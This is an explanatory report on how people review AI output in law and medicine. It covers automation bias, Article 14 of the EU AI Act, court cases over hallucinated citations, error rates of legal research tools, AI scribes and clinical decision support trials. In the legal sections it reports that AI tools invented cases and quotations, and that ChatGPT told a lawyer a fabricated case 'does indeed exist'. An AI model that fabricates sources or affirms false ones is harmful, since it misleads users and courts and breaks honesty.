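The score covered all six cases and several parts of the doctors' reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often they caught errors. The doctors saw the coloured ratings and the general accuracy figure together, so it is unclear which helped them. The trial may also overstate how well the AI raters perform, because models probably spot a planted error more easily than one they tend to make themselves.

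Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, tested models at both writing and critiquing. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high searched the web and proposed updates to a German guideline on a group of lymphomas. The official revision, published that October, contained 30 substantive changes. Gemini anticipated 37% of them and o4-mini-high 40%. The researchers counted 36 errors in Gemini's draft and 62 in o4-mini-high's, and found that o4-mini-high had invented 12 studies.

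The models acted as critics of 28 recently updated guidelines. Gemini listed suspected errors, and o4-mini-high then verified and filtered the list. They found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, mostly grammatical mistakes and misspelt medical terms. They also found content errors in most guidelines. One was a mistake in the formula for a leukaemia risk score, which could have made a high-risk patient appear low-risk. Running the models cost less than $0.50 per guideline, and a person needed 10 to 15 minutes to check what they had flagged.

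Knauer and colleagues conclude that models are currently more useful as critics than as authors, but the two tasks were not equally hard, because models acting as authors had to predict what a committee would decide, while models acting as critics could succeed by finding any error. Nobody reread the 28 guidelines in full, so the number of errors the critics missed is unknown. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones would probably write better drafts. The case for using an AI critic doesn't depend on whether models are better critics than authors, because a person can often verify a flagged error much faster than she could find it.

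An AI critic has the same blind spots as the model it checks when both learned the same mistake or lack the same fact. This is likely if they are versions of one model or see the same incomplete documents. A model from another company may not catch an outdated rule, because both models may have learned it from the same uncorrected texts. If the user entered only the date the parties signed a contract, no critic can work out when the breach occurred.

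Suppose an AI report contains 50 errors, and the critic catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, ten remain. If it can't recognise half of them because it shares the misconception behind them, 30 remain, and its approval may make the human reviewer less careful.

The best remedy is to give the critic evidence that the author model did not use, such as the guideline text that the checking model had in the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues. A firm should also test the critic on real errors made by the author model, because a critic that catches every planted error may still miss real ones.

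### Dividing cases between people and AI

An organisation can also choose which cases a person sees. Poursoltan and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop from a *human on the loop*, who reviews selected cases after the AI has acted. A hospital can first run the tool without showing staff its output, compare that output with what happens to patients, and then set rules for which cases go to staff.

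Suppose an AI tool is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases. A hospital sends the 200 cases in which the tool is least confident to doctors, who decide them without seeing its answer and get ten wrong. If the tool was wrong in 30 of those 200 cases, its other ten errors remain among the 800 cases the doctors didn't see, so the total is 20 errors. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 answers and caught 40% of the tool's errors would leave 24, despite reviewing five times as many cases.

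But if the tool's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 cases contain only about eight of its errors. The total is then 42 errors, more than the tool would make alone.

The radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues supports dividing cases between the AI and radiologists over having radiologists read them with the AI's help. The main danger of dividing cases is that the AI will make an error in a case that no person sees. A hospital can audit a random sample of the cases left to the AI, and if it finds no errors, it can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the AI's error rate in those cases.

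### Responsibility without control

Rules that require human review may do harm if the review doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. The policies then legitimise flawed tools and give the public a false sense of security, because an agency can answer objections to a tool by pointing to the person who reviews its output. When the tool fails, the blame falls on front-line staff instead of the agency that bought it or the company that sold it.

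Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this shift of blame after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, as EPIC summarises the idea, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology instead. A newspaper column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, applies the term to the safety driver of an Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to become complacent.

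Whether a reviewer deserves the blame depends on how much control she had. The Delaware lawyer is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, because the lawyer could have read *Perconti* before signing. A nurse who has to approve an AI recommendation every 30 seconds would be a better example, because she has little time to check each one.

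The experiments partly support Green. In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants given wrong advice did worse than people with no AI, even when the design included forcing functions. But Green accepts that forcing functions can help, and the trial of accuracy ratings suggests that better design can improve doctors' decisions. Walter (2023) concludes more narrowly that organisations should use human monitors only where evidence shows they prevent harm in that specific case.

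A reviewer who catches a third of the errors is better than none if she rarely changes correct answers to wrong ones and the agency would have used the tool anyway. If the agency could not have justified using the tool without her, her presence may do more harm than good.

Green proposes that before adopting a tool, agencies justify it, show evidence that the planned human review works, and obtain democratic approval. They could gather some of that evidence by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them. Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people usually can't avoid, so his argument applies less directly to a lawyer who chooses her own research tool.

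### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit the dangers of "high-risk" systems. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) report in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the European Commission estimated that these make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. They believe Article 14 of the Act is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

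*Article 14*, as consolidated on the European Commission's website, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable reviewers to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

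The article requires awareness of automation bias, not its prevention. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may try to meet this requirement by just displaying a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, since flawed advice misled even the trained doctors in Qazi's trial. Providers might also comply by encouraging too much doubt about the system, which would lead reviewers to reject correct answers.

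The duty also falls only on the provider, which controls the interface and instructions. The organisation that uses the system can influence the bias too, because it controls the reviewer's workload. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose competent reviewers, but Article 14 doesn't require it to make them aware of automation bias. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum time for review.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law,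 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a date of 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the extra burden on companies to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also softens the AI Act's staff training rule. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now have to take measures to help develop that literacy. Laux and Ruschemeier want the coming standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and the organisations that use their systems accountable.

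## Human review in law

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal civil case certifies that they believe its arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. The lawyer must form this belief "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", but does not guarantee that it is correct. A lawyer who later relies on the filing in court certifies this again.

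### Why the duty stays with the lawyer

In June 2023, Judge Castel applied this rule to AI in *Mata v. Avianca*. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the plaintiff, had researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented at least six of the decisions cited. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

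Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He held that an inadequate inquiry might merely be unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry was bad faith. The fine was also for standing by the cases after Avianca and the court could not find them. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early.

The English High Court took a similar view two years later. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, even when someone else did the research. She compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work, so a lawyer can delegate the checking but remains responsible for it.

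The rule exists partly because judges cannot redo the research behind every filing, and partly because lawyers lose little from their own errors unless the court penalizes them. An invented case wastes the opponent's money and the court's time, and it may take the place of a sound argument that could have helped the client.

Using a specialist product does not remove the duty. *United States v. Farris* (2026), a federal appeals ruling from the Sixth Circuit, concerned Steven Howe, a lawyer appointed by a lower court to represent a man in a drug-trafficking case. One of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool of the legal database Westlaw, to produce a first draft of the appeal brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours but left in three quotations that CoCounsel had invented and attributed to real authorities, much as the doctors in Biro's study edited faulty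 drafts without removing the errors.

The judges noticed the errors themselves. They refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. They also held that he should have supervised the AI's work himself or had another lawyer do it, rather than leaving it to "staff."

In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, advised in Formal Opinion 512 that how much a lawyer should check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read the remaining contracts. However, the Sixth Circuit expects lawyers to examine every citation in a filing rather than just a sample.

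### Five steps for checking a citation

A full check of a cited authority answers five questions in order:

1. Does it exist? The lawyer looks it up in an official source or legal database and confirms that the name, court and date match.
2. Does it contain the quotation? She searches for the exact words and reads the text around them, because a court may be quoting an argument that it goes on to reject.
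3. Does it hold what the answer claims? She reads the outcome and the reasons for it.
4. Is it still good law? She uses a citator, a service that lists later decisions and shows whether any of them overruled the case. For a statute, she checks which version was in force at the relevant time.
5. Does it fit the facts? She compares the facts that decided the case with her client's.

Many almost-right errors survive the first two steps. In *Ayinde*, a barrister wrote that a housing statute "requires" a council to provide accommodation while it reviews a homelessness decision. The statute is real, but it provides that the council "may" do so. In a 2024 test summarised in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the research tool Lexis+ AI described the rule in *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

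| Error | Stop after step 1 | Stop after step 2 | First caught at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case (*Mata*) | Caught | Caught | Step 1 |
| Invented quotation from a real case (*Farris*) | Missed | Caught | Step 2 |
| "May" turned into "requires" (*Ayinde*) | Missed | Missed | Step 3 |
| Overruled case described as good law (*Arturo D.*) | Missed | Missed | Step 4 |
| Correct law applied to the wrong facts | Missed | Missed | Step 5 |

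All three of Howe's faulty citations would have passed the first step. The second step would have caught them, but only because CoCounsel had put the invented words in quotation marks. The brief also claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld the ruling that increased the sentence. Without quotation marks, that claim, like the false statements in the corrected *Leiske v. Kidd* brief, would have gone unnoticed until someone read the decision.

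Another of Howe's citations, *United States v. Anthony*, would have failed the fifth step even if he had described it correctly. The court set aside a similar increase, but only because of how the lower court had counted the people involved, an issue irrelevant to the Farris appeal. The defendant in *Anthony* had also admitted to directing others, whereas Farris's brief denied that he had done so.

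Even the first step, checking that a case exists, can mislead. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, one of the invented cases, was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". Castel later attached the fake opinion to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis added the opinion to their databases, with links to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed it within a few days.

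Court rules may encourage lawyers to stop checking too early. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read this as covering only the first two steps, which software can largely perform. A citator also automates part of the fourth step, but the third and fifth require someone to read the case and know the client's situation.

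The check should come after the last AI edit, because that edit may change a quotation the lawyer has already verified. The lawyer also needs to search separately for missing authorities, because the five steps test only what the answer cites. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases they know of, but a lawyer who relies on the AI's list may never learn of a case it omits.

### Error rates of legal research tools

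In the 2024 test, Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement, so the rates below are per answer, not per claim. The last column leaves out incomplete answers, such as refusals, to show how often the tools were wrong when they gave a complete answer.

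| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | over 60% | about 17% | over 40% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar overall hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved its rate by leaving most questions without a complete answer. Its complete answers were wrong about twice as often as those from Lexis+ AI. GPT-4, without access to a legal database, hallucinated in 43% of its answers.

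LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That promise covers little more than the first step of the check. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case and attributed it to him. Questions with false premises are harder than most, so the overall rates may overstate how often the tools fail in ordinary use.

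Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate, but LLRX notes criticism that the companies had not made their data public. The researchers' labels were also uncertain, because even trained reviewers can disagree about whether a legal answer is wrong. When a second person evaluated the answers, the two reviewers agreed on 85% of them.

Vals AI, a testing company, got better results with tools from July 2025. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, three specialist tools answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for lawyers. Vals tested different products and measured accuracy instead of hallucination, so the results do not show how much the tools in the earlier test improved. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required comparing the law of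 many states.

The lawyers' review can still be useful even though they scored lower than the tool. A lawyer who finds the right answer less often than the tool may be good at checking whether a case supports a statement, because the tool has already found the case. Her lower score suggests, however, that she should open the case rather than rely on her memory of the law.

These figures are old for such a fast-changing field, and newer models probably make fewer errors. Howe's firm acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, more than a year after the test by Magesh and colleagues. The *Farris* brief therefore shows that a later specialist tool could still invent quotations, although one brief can't show how often this happened.

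Errors are also likely to remain more common in some areas than others. One study described by LLRX tested 2024 models on the same legal scenarios set in different cities, and the hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. In a law school exam, OpenAI's o3 applied a well-known administrative law doctrine that the Supreme Court had overruled in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. Lawyers should therefore check local and recently changed law most closely.

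### What AI does to lawyers' work

A tool's error rate does not measure how well people work when they use it. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis. GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 127 law students to use Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. Vincent AI is a legal tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation, and o1-preview was an early model designed to reason through a problem before answering. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%.

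Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but introduced hallucinations. Those using Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as students without AI. The difference depends on these two 2024 tools, but it also shows that students left some of o1-preview's errors in their finished work. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, the companies supplied the tools for free but did not fund the trial.

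The students did not have to sign their work and file it in court, so the productivity gains do not show whether Yuvaraj is right that checking cancels much of the time saved.

In a study published in April 2026, Bednar and colleagues tested whether using AI weakens a lawyer's own reasoning. About 100 law students worked on an unfamiliar problem about restrictions attached to personal property. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the four tasks:

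1. The students had 75 minutes to summarise a legal rule from five sources. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other had no AI.
2. Both groups answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. Both groups spent up to an hour applying the rule to a client's case without AI, but could consult their own summaries.
4. Both groups had 20 minutes to revise the resulting memo with Gemini.

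The students with AI wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also did better on the third task, when neither group had AI. Schwarcz, who worked on all three trials, said in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that AI had helped these students understand the legal framework. But their advantage may have come partly from having better summaries to consult. They showed no loss of comprehension on the second task, which they did without notes.

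In the final task, AI revision improved weak memos but made some strong ones worse. Schwarcz suggests that tiredness and time pressure contributed. Chance may have contributed too, because a memo that scores well partly because of a generous grader will tend to score lower next time, whatever the student does. Every student revised with AI, so the trial can't show how the memos would have changed without it.

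A good lawyer still has reason to be careful with AI revision, because the AI is now the reviewer in the cost formula and can make correct answers wrong. She can limit the damage by asking for a list of suggested changes and accepting or rejecting each one, instead of comparing two complete drafts when she is tired.

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with experienced law teachers. Sixteen US professors wrote and answered 40 questions that students might ask about contract law. They then made 2,918 comparisons between answers without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred the AI answer to the human one 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as potentially harmful to students' learning, compared with 12.1% of answers by other professors.

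The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. They tested several systems, including Google's NotebookLM, and performance varied among them. Reason's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* notes that differences in writing style explained only part of the preference for AI. These results are strong evidence that AI can explain established doctrine well and that human experts are a fallible standard. They are weaker evidence for relying on AI in legal research, because a good explanation doesn't help a court if the cited case has been overruled.

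### What the count of court cases leaves out

Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about hallucinated material. It listed 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. Williams cites more than 2,293 incidents, perhaps because the total grows quickly. The database contained about 270 US cases in October 2025. By early June 2026 it contained 1,058, and people without lawyers were responsible for about 60% of them, according to UNC Law Library.

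The database cannot show how often lawyers' use of AI leads to errors, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. The count could rise even if each filing became more reliable, because more lawyers use AI, judges look for its errors more often, or both. With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database omits errors that nobody noticed or that the parties corrected without a ruling.

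The same problem affects conclusions about who makes the errors. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had up to 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less because they have fewer staff, but large firms may also catch more errors before filing. The analysis also did not compare how much court work small and large firms do. Of the 34 cases that named an AI tool, half involved ChatGPT, and others involved products from Westlaw and Lexis.

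Misdescribed law is probably the most undercounted error. Anyone who searches for an invented case will discover the problem, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it was misdescribed. A false description can also look like ordinary advocacy, since lawyers often argue for a generous reading of a precedent. Castel quotes an earlier ruling that "merely incorrect legal statements" do not justify sanctions under Rule 11, so a judge may reject the argument without asking where it came from.

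Suppose filings contain 100 invented cases and 100 misdescribed ones, and courts report 90 of the invented cases and 20 of the misdescribed ones. A database of those reports would show 110 errors, 82% of them invented cases, although the two kinds were equally common in the filings. Even for *Mata*, which became famous for its invented cases, Charlotin's database lists seven misrepresented authorities alongside ten fabricated ones.

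### The opposing side as a reviewer

In litigation, the opposing side also reads each filing and has good reason to look for mistakes. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cited cases, and that the few they found did not support the arguments. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the other side reported the errors within five days. Opponents also do their own research, so they have evidence that did not come from the filer's AI tool.

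This protection has gaps. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to check a citation, and one who used the same AI tool may have the same wrong account of the law. Opponents also have less reason to correct errors that help them, such as when the filer's AI overlooked the best argument for the filer's client.

Judges don't always catch errors. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, describes a New Jersey federal judge who withdrew an opinion in July 2025 because it contained invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. She argues for strong restraint in using generative AI in law, partly because fluent answers encourage lawyers to rely on it too much. Cases like this show that errors get through but not how often, so they are better evidence for checking AI output than for avoiding AI.

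Legal advice, unlike a court filing, usually has no opposing reader. Suppose a lawyer catches 60% of the errors in an AI draft. If an opponent catches half of the rest, 20% of the original errors survive in a court filing, compared with 40% in a letter of advice. Sharp held that the duty to check also applies to advice, but courts will rarely see these letters.

Such an error can stay hidden, as in the earlier example of a contract claim, where the AI counts the six years from signing instead of from the breach three years later. A client who asks seven years after signing will hear that the claim lapsed a year ago, when two years remain. If the client gives up the claim, the other party has no reason to mention the mistake and may never learn of it.

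When no opposing lawyer will challenge important advice, a firm can ask a second lawyer to argue against it before it goes out. The first lawyer can also ask the AI for the strongest authority against her conclusion. Schwartz did the opposite in *Mata*. He told ChatGPT to "argue" for the answer he wanted and then to find cases that supported it. The second lawyer needs the client's file as well as the draft advice, because the draft alone would not show that the AI had counted from the wrong date.

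## Human review in medicine

No opposing side reads a doctor's notes for mistakes, so the patient's safety depends more on when the doctor sees the AI's work and what else she can see. She may edit an AI draft, make her own decisions while the AI checks them for errors, read images that the AI has sorted, or sign off on a case after the AI has questioned the patient.

### Editing replies to patients

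Many patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and AI can draft the replies. A July 2026 Dartmouth press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, warns that editing these drafts may take doctors longer than writing their own replies. It cites an analysis of 146,000 conversations.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) collected patients' messages and the replies that clinicians had written themselves. The study used about 144,000 of these conversations to train models and drew its test cases from the rest. It did not time any doctors or send AI drafts to patients.

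The researchers trained a judge model to compare each draft with a clinician's reply and estimate how much the clinician would have to add and delete. The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt listing the themes of a good reply. On 100 partly synthetic messages, its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The combined score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as 26% less editing.

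That would leave about 74% of the work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that editing 75% of a message may take a doctor longer than writing it from scratch. This probably explains the press release's warning, but his figure is an estimate, and he also says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages.

The score probably overstates the editing needed, because it counts a sentence as a deletion whenever the clinician's own reply lacks it, and a busy doctor would leave many harmless sentences in. When Seegmiller and colleagues scored one clinician's reply as a draft for another's, it got only 0.24, so the best AI drafts were about as close to a doctor's reply as a colleague's reply would have been.

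The drafts rarely ask questions, which is a more serious problem. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small open models with no special instructions did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

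Doctors may not add the missing questions, because they left many errors uncorrected in the drafts in Biro's simulation. Listing the themes in the prompt raised the small models' rate of symptom questions to 26%, so better instructions help. Newer models may do even better.

### Who removes the errors from medical notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the medical note. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of these tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in machine-written notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That figure comes from an older technology and depends largely on the work of people other than doctors, so it does not establish that doctors catch most errors.

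The original study is *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). It examined 217 notes that doctors at two US health organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The percentages are the proportion of notes that contained at least one clinically significant error.

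| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. In a clinic where AI drafts go straight to doctors without a transcriptionist's review, the doctors would see more of the easy errors. They might catch a larger share of the errors they see than Zhou's doctors did, but the study can't show how large.

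In one case, a doctor dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it when they checked the note. The sentence still looked like a complete prescription. Delay may have made such errors harder to notice, because doctors signed half the notes more than 23 hours after getting them back.

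Speech recognition often produces nonsense that a reader can spot, such as "cereal" for "serial", but a language model writes fluently even when it is wrong. O'Kane and colleagues cite estimates that 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes are hallucinated and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contain information that the notes wrongly omit. About 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, which works out to roughly six serious hallucinations per 1,000 note sentences and six serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences.

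Checking also takes time. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Most studies in the review still found that AI scribes reduced time spent on notes, but many had no control group, and studies with financial ties to the product reported savings more consistently. In a randomised trial of two commercial scribes, only one saved time compared with usual care.

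### An assistant that interrupts

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician writes the note and makes the decisions, and an assistant called AI Consult checks them. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends a clinician's notes so far to GPT-4o whenever she leaves an important field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern that she can choose to read. A red pop-up signals a serious concern that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her decision.

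Clinicians ignored alerts when there were too many, so Penda stopped the tool from requesting tests that its clinics could not perform. Advice also had to arrive before clinicians explained the plan to the patient, because changing the plan afterwards was awkward.

Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%, respectively.

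Clinicians did not use the tool well in the first month, when the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert was about the same whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda then coached its staff, appointed a colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests that they learned from the advice.

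The raters still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last response on the diagnosis was a green tick, and a treatment error in 33.6% of those where its last response on treatment was green. Some of these may be differences of opinion, because two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance. Even so, a clinician who treats a green tick as clearance risks missing an error that the tool did not flag.

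The ratings were based on records, so better note-keeping could account for some of the improvement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. A later randomised trial by a mostly separate team measured what happened to patients. It was published on 26 June, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

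*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial that enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

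Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's records more highly. Failure within two weeks was rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement. Some errors may also take longer to cause harm. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says she would have missed an infant's possible heart defect without the tool.

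The trial also points to under-reliance. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Because so much of the advice was good, clinicians had probably followed it too little in most of these cases. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool did not noticeably lengthen visits.

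An assistant that suggests diagnoses throughout the visit may create more over-reliance than one that intervenes only after an error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant of the first kind, based on GPT-4o, with 13 doctors and 260 difficult simulated consultations. Doctors listed up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of cases with the assistant and 62.3% without it.

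When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases. But doctors who could not see the suggestion reached the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8% of cases, so most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to over-reliance or to chance.

### Sorting mammograms

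MASAI, the Swedish trial described earlier, used AI to decide which mammograms still needed the usual two radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read images with a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious spots.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement found 29% more cancers and reduced the reading work by 44%. A 44% cut from two readings per woman leaves an average of about 1.1, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reading. A radiologist still looked at every image, so an image that the AI wrongly scored low missed only the second reading.

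The final results concern *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a normal result. These are the best available evidence of what the radiologists and the AI missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it.

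Lund University describes this as 12% fewer cancers, 82 compared with 93. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would count as no worse than standard screening, and the result meets that test.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the increase in detection.

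The trial tested the sorting and the marks together, so it can't separate their effects. It also used version 1.7 of the software, Transpara. In a comparison on past Norwegian images, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A better version may therefore send more of the visible cancers to two readers without helping to find those that screening already misses.

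### Taking the history

A doctor can also leave the interview to the AI and make the decision later. Google's researchers tested this with AMIE, a medical chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, the work has three steps:

1. AMIE questions the patient but gives no individual medical advice. A second AI agent checks each reply and removes any advice.
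2. AMIE writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
3. A doctor reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

In 60 scenarios with actors playing patients, AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who worked under the same restrictions. After a supervising doctor's review, the final decisions in AMIE's cases were also better. Reviewing these cases took less time than full consultations did in earlier research.

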